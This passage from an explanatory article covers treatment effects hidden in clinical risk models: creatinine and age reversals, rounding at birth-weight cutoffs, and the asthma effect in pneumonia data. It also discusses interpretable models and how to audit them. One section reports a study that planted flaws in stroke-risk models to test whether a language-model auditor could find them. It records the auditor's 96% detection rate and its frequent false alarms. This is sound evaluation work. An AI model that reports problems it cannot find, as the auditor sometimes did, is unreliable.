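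Even so, the missing operations can't explain the whole estimated rise in deaths. There were about 1.2 extra deaths for every operation not performed (2.1 divided by 1.7), which is impossible if surgery is the only difference. Either other care also changed at 80, or chance enlarged the gap in deaths, which is possible given the wide confidence interval. The journalist Gene Emery reported that the difference in deaths had faded after a year and that the study did not check whether patients received stents instead. In PBS's *How the psychology of a $4.99 price tag might influence who undergoes heart surgery*, Olenski cautioned against concluding that surgeons should operate on many more 80-year-olds. The study makes less aggressive care a credible explanation for the MIMIC jump at 80, but bypass surgery after a heart attack is only a small part of intensive care.

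Researchers have argued for longer about birth weight. Babies under 1,500 grams are classed as having very low birth weight, and hospitals often give them extra care. Almond, Doyle, Kowalski and Williams (2010) compared American newborns on either side of that line and estimated that the extra care lowered mortality. Babies just under the line did better than slightly heavier ones, the same kind of reversal that Lengerich and colleagues look for.

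Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2011), in *Saving Babies?*, showed that the estimates changed greatly when they left out babies whose recorded weight was right at the cutoff. *Running and Jumping Variables in RD Designs* traces the problem to rounding. In American birth records from 1983 to 2002, hospitals measured weight most precisely for the children of white and highly educated mothers, so less healthy babies were over-represented at round weights. Babies recorded at exactly 1,500 grams are grouped with the heavier babies, so a cluster of sicker babies at that weight makes the lighter group look safer by comparison. The same bias appears at every multiple of 100 grams, whether or not treatment changes there.

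Almond's team responded in *The Role of Hospital Heterogeneity in Measuring Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (2012), where they again found large jumps in medical care at 1,500 grams. In *Early Life Health Interventions and Academic Achievement* (2013), Bharadwaj, Løken and Neilson used the same cutoff in Chile and Norway and found that children who received the extra care had lower mortality and higher school test scores. So the treatment effect is probably real, though rounding inflated the original American estimate.

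Rounding could plausibly explain the blood pressure jump in the pneumonia data, since staff who read a gauge by hand often round to the nearest ten. It is a much weaker explanation for creatinine and sodium, which laboratory machines measure, or for age. *Unraveling the Implications of Digit Bias in Digital Health* (Suzuki, Nagasu and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on left-digit bias and the preference for particular numbers, and concludes that nobody has yet adequately quantified their effects on health care.

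### The estimate of 8,000 deaths

The November 2022 abstract's figure of 8,000 excess deaths a year refers to the creatinine reversal. The abstract does not explain how the figure was calculated. The main text of the 2025 article does not repeat it, and the authors give no reason for dropping it.

Any such estimate multiplies a number of patients by an avoidable risk per patient. A total of 8,000 could mean 400,000 patients whose risk is 2 percentage points too high, or 100,000 whose risk is 8 points too high. Hospital statistics can supply the number of patients, but the avoidable risk is much harder to estimate. Subtracting severe patients' risk from moderate patients' risk would assume that treatment explains the whole difference and would work equally well for the moderate group. Muscle mass, long-term kidney disease or the timing of blood tests could each make that assumption false.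 If the estimate came from MIMIC, it also extrapolated from one Boston hospital to the whole country.

Randomised trials have tested a related question by assigning patients with severe acute kidney injury to early or delayed dialysis. Grolleau, Porcher and colleagues (2022), in *Personalization of renal replacement therapy initiation*, reanalysed two of them because such trials "may have missed differences in survival" by mixing patients at different levels of risk. The trials varied when dialysis began rather than the creatinine level that triggered it, so they don't directly test that threshold. But if earlier dialysis saved lives at all levels of risk, the trials should have shown it.

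Lengerich and colleagues now ask whether more consistent treatment at lower creatinine levels would reduce deaths among patients with levels between about 2.0 and 4.5 mg/dL. They write that prospective studies, which follow patients from the start, will be needed in a range of medical settings to establish a definite causal link between thresholds and outcomes.

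## Do black-box models hide these effects?

The November 2022 abstract of "Death by Round Numbers" claimed that all accurate models learn these effects of treatment and that only interpretable models reveal them. Combined with the lessons Caruana draws from the pneumonia project, this makes an argument for glass-box models in medicine with five premises:

1. Hospital records mix untreated risk with the effect of care.
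2. Every accurate model trained on the records learns the mixture.
3. Learning it makes a model more accurate on test patients, so accuracy can't expose it.
4. Only an interpretable model reveals it.
5. Experts who see it can correct it.

Critics of ordinary risk models accept that the records mix patients' underlying risk with the effects of treatment. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) write in *The risks of risk assessment* that using a model that ignores treatment means assuming doctors will keep treating patients as they did in the years the data cover.

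Severe sodium excess is an example of how this could do harm. In the MIMIC data, patients with very high sodium appear safer than those with slightly raised sodium, probably because they get more fluids. If a hospital used predicted risk to decide whom to treat first, the patients with very high sodium would move down the list. Lengerich and colleagues warn of this and of a worse possibility with creatinine, where software could withhold treatment and so keep a patient's level high, because high values look safe. They report no case of either, and the pneumonia team never used its neural network on patients.

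Van Geloven and colleagues describe a near miss with a different cause. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, an analysis of more than 17 million British adults estimated that current smokers had a lower risk of dying from covid-19 than non-smokers. Policymakers at first concluded that smoking was protective, and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield people at high risk. The estimate was probably low because the model adjusted for lung disease, which smoking can cause. The model was not a black box, and the danger came from how people interpreted an estimate that anyone could read.

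### Do all accurate models learn the effects?

For a long time, researchers only inferred that black-box models hide these effects. The pneumonia team reasoned that if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the more accurate neural network must have found it too. Caruana and colleagues did not check whether boosted trees have similar age jumps. In a footnote to their 2015 study, they wrote that they "assume" the jumps occur there but go unnoticed because the models are harder to read.

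In the 2025 article, Lengerich and colleagues report that the effects for asthma, chest pain and chronic lung disease are "not sensitive to the model class or algorithm". One would expect this of a yes-or-no feature. If asthmatics in the records die less often than similar patients, almost any method will give asthma a negative weight, as logistic regression did in the 1990s.

According to the article's methods section, neural networks and GAMs built from splines miss jumps that trees can pick up. The article also describes its GAMs and neural networks as comparably accurate. By its account, then, an accurate model can miss a jump. Plain logistic regression gives sodium a single slope, so it can't learn the sodium reversal, yet on the pneumonia data it was only slightly less accurate than the best model.

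Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, tested neural networks on artificial data whose true curves they knew. The larger network followed the curves closely but sometimes fell short where a curve changed sharply. In bicycle rental data, they raised the outcome by one unit whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, and a network trained on the altered data learned the bump. A neural network can therefore learn a large jump, though it may well blur a small one.

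Liu and Yang (2026) found similar evidence in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They trained four kinds of model on the same stroke patients, and all four were almost equally accurate, with AUCs between 0.789 and 0.794. A language model then searched them for problems, and most of those it found were steps. It listed 1.5 problems per search for logistic regression, 4.1 for neural networks, 19.0 for boosted trees and 22.5 for EBMs. Many of the extra steps may be noise that the smoother models correctly left out. Either way, accuracy is a poor guide to which steps a model contains.

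### Why test accuracy doesn't expose them

In his 2022 talk, Caruana pointed out that a model "is rewarded with high accuracy on test set" for learning patterns like the asthma one, because the test patients received the same care as the patients used for fitting. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 9% of asthmatics with pneumonia die under the usual hospital care and 20% would die at home. A doctor needs to know the 20% figure before sending someone home, but a model that predicted it would look badly wrong on the test records, where the death rate is 9%.

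Testing the model on future patients doesn't reveal the error as long as their care stays the same. *From algorithms to action* says more generally that a model can be highly accurate in such tests without being useful for treatment decisions. The error would show up only once doctors had changed their treatment because of the model, and by then they would have sent some asthmatics home. Both *From algorithms to action* and van Geloven and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly assigns whole hospitals to use the model or not and compares how their patients fare.

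### Explaining a black box from outside

Many researchers try to explain a black-box model after training it, usually with a second, simpler model that imitates its predictions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because one that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that matches it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. The explanation may also rely on different features from the black box, and anyone looking for errors has to check both models.

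SHAP, a popular tool, divides each prediction into contributions from individual features. Van Ness, Block and Udell (2024), in *DNAMite*, call SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, "inexact and prone to approximation bias".

But researchers can sometimes find an effect without fully explaining the model. The pneumonia team could have tested its neural network for the asthma effect without looking inside it. The team could have entered each asthmatic's record twice, once with asthma and once without, and compared the predictions. It could have done the same for chest pain and every other feature.

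Caruana's work with Tan supports this. They trained a neural network on the pneumonia data, then fitted a GAM to the network's predictions instead of the patients' outcomes, so the GAM's curves described the network. In one test, they gave the network features that medical experts had sorted into bands. They fitted the GAM using only the exact measurements and the network's predictions, yet its curves for blood oxygen and breathing rate changed at the experts' cut points.

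The method also found that, in a set of credit records, 15 of 16 features affected a neural network's predictions in the expected direction and one had the opposite effect. Tan and colleagues confirmed this by changing that feature directly and observing the predictions. Curves built from SHAP values showed the same reversal, as did partial dependence, which sets one feature to the same value for everyone and averages the predictions.

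Small jumps are harder to recover. On the pneumonia data, the GAM's predictions typically differed from the network's by 0.35 points of log-odds, compared with 0.46 for the SHAP curves and 0.47 for partial dependence. Tan and colleagues found the partial dependence curves much too smooth, so these curves could easily hide a jump. Even the GAM's typical difference is larger than the asthma effect of about 0.22 points, although errors for individual patients can cancel out in an average curve. Rudin's objection is therefore stronger for fine detail than for broad reversals.

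Commercial vendors often provide only a model's predictions, so hospitals may have to query the model. A hospital could fit an EBM to its own records, but that would show the treatment effects in those records, not what the vendor's model learned from data elsewhere.

### An audit with planted flaws

Liu and Yang tested directly whether queries are enough. They used data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained each of their four kinds of model to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. They made three copies of each of the eight resulting models and planted one flaw in each copy. Some flaws made the model underestimate a subgroup's risk by one point of log-odds, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some added a one-point step at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure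 or time since the stroke.

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could write code that sent invented patients to the model being audited and returned the predictions, but it could not see that model's workings and did not know which models had a planted flaw. Liu and Yang set the rules in advance for judging its answers and ran each audit three times.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96% (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%), and listed it first in 68 of those. All three failures were on the same model, the one with the smallest reversed effect. A conventional script that could also only query the models found all 24 flaws. Liu and Yang wrote the script knowing which kinds of flaw to look for, and gave it a list of established risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, but its instructions named the three kinds of flaw.

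The auditor also raised many false or trivial alarms. A program could check 1,089 of the problems it reported, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failures described something real but small, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. The auditor also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw.

The effects in the pneumonia data are smaller than the planted flaws. Each planted step was a full point of log-odds, more than four times the size of the asthma effect. Even the one reversal that GPT-6 Astra missed was of a 0.29-point effect, which is larger than the asthma effect. Pneumonia risk rises by 0.15 points between ages 82 and 86, and Liu and Yang counted a reported step as confirmed only if it reached 0.25. Their result shows that queries can find large errors of a known kind, but not how often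 they would find a modest treatment effect that nobody had thought to look for.

The experiment also tested how much it helps to see inside a model. Besides listing problems, GPT-6 Astra wrote a formula to imitate each model. For the two neural networks without planted flaws, the formulas explained 94.7% of the variation in predictions when GPT-6 Astra used queries alone, and 95.1% when it could also read the networks' internal weights. So it is too strong to claim that people can see what a model has learned only if it is interpretable. A glass-box model is still more convenient and exact, because its curves show exactly how it makes predictions and nobody has to design the right queries. The formulas had a median of 128 terms, far too many for a doctor to take in at a glance.

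### What people do with the curves

A readable model helps only if its readers notice the problems in it. At University Hospital Münster in Germany, two senior physicians and a developer inspected an EBM that predicts which intensive-care patients will return or die within three days of leaving the unit. They spent four hours on its 85 graphs, about three minutes each, found problems in 33 and removed 18.

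The team made at least one discovery that would have been difficult with a black box. Several curves for a blood-clotting test looked wrong, and the team realised that in 2019 the hospital had changed how it measured clotting. But the team most often removed a graph because nobody could interpret it, and all five graphs that combined two features were removed for this reason. The team judged that 13 graphs contradicted medical knowledge but removed only six of those. The final model's AUC was 0.680, compared with 0.681 for the 80 single-feature curves before the inspection, so removing the suspect curves barely changed how well the model ranked patients.

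The team also noticed that its members made up explanations for curves without clear evidence, and relied on the model more when a curve was harder to understand. This is a problem for any method that asks doctors to explain odd shapes, because they can easily attribute almost any fall in risk to better care. The team expected that another group of reviewers would often have made different choices.

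Language models can help read these graphs. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) converted the graphs of several GAMs into text and gave them to GPT-4, which found the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs. For creatinine in the pneumonia data, it called the fall in risk above 5 mg/dL surprising and suggested two causes, a shortage of patients in that range and more aggressive care. A clinician rated the answer accurate and potentially useful. But published papers had already described the pneumonia data, so GPT-4 may have learned the treatment explanation in training. Bordt and colleagues advise treating such answers as hypotheses for experts to verify.

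Liu and Yang checked hypotheses of this kind against data. From the models without planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra extracted 601 relationships that were not established medical knowledge. Of these, 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. Among the relationships that also appeared in the original patients' data, 33% held, about the same as the 30% for relationships found by a simple statistical search. Most surprising relationships in an accurate model may therefore be noise. The check filters out chance patterns, but it doesn't separate biology from treatment, because if hospitals go on giving asthmatics the same care, later asthmatics will also die less often.

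### Editing the model

Caruana advises against trying to fix the asthma effect by leaving asthma out of the data. Other features, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease, overlap with asthma, and a model trained without asthma can learn part of the same effect through them, where it is harder to see. On his 2022 slides he recommends keeping every suspect feature, letting the model "become as biased as it can be", and then deleting or redrawing the curves that look wrong.

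A GAM is easy to edit. Each curve averages zero, so an editor can delete one without shifting the average risk score. An editor who thinks asthma is dangerous can also redraw the asthma curve so that it adds risk.

Whether to edit the model depends on its use. The original suits an insurer, who needs to forecast deaths under the usual care, and redrawing the asthma graph would make those forecasts worse. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs a different number, so an organisation that does both jobs would have to keep two versions of the model.

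Editing the model does not produce the number the hospital needs, which is the patient's untreated risk. For an asthmatic who is otherwise average, the pneumonia model predicts a risk of about 8.9%. Deleting the asthma term raises this to 10.9%, the average for all patients. But if asthma is as dangerous in pneumonia as the doctors believed, the risk at home is higher still, and the curve doesn't show by how much. An expert who redraws the graph replaces an estimate from data with an opinion, though the opinion may well be safer.

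Experts can also correct only what looks wrong. A curve that rises smoothly with age may still be lower at some ages because those patients received better care. After an editor removes the odd shapes, the curves still show risk under the care that patients received.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment plan

Van Geloven and colleagues propose that a model meant to guide a treatment decision should specify the options and predict the patient's risk under each one. For pneumonia, the model would predict both the risk of death if the hospital admits the patient and the risk if it sends the patient home.

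Adding treatment to an ordinary model is not enough to achieve this. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of PREDICT, a model of heart disease and stroke based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it predicts an 11% risk over five years. If the user changes the entry to "no medication", the prediction falls to 8%. The drug is unlikely to be harming her. Doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk but is not included in the model.

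Fitting the model only to untreated patients causes the same problem, because doctors had reasons for leaving those patients untreated. Some models have the opposite flaw because they are fitted only to treated patients. A review examined 58 studies that predicted death among patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, but 11 of them aimed to help doctors decide whom to put on the machine.

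The conditions for estimating untreated risk from hospital records apply here too, and researchers also need to know when each treatment started and stopped. The larger pneumonia dataset doesn't meet these conditions because it includes nobody treated at home, so no method, readable or not, could show from that dataset alone what happens to asthmatics at home.

Van Geloven and colleagues add that more data and more flexible algorithms do not remove these biases, and that people are prone to misread the output of tools for explaining a model in the same ways they misread a table of coefficients. Their proposal is compatible with readable models, because a model that predicts risk under each treatment can itself be a GAM. An odd curve in that GAM might help experts notice an influence the analysis left out.

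In intensive care, doctors make the same decision repeatedly as a patient's condition changes. *Risk-based decision making* (2023) extends the approach to such cases, with new predictions at each point where doctors might act. The doctor and patient still make the choice, rather than an algorithm prescribing a whole course of treatment. For a patient whose creatinine is 4 mg/dL this morning, the model would predict the risk with and without starting dialysis now, and doctors could run it again tomorrow with the new blood results.
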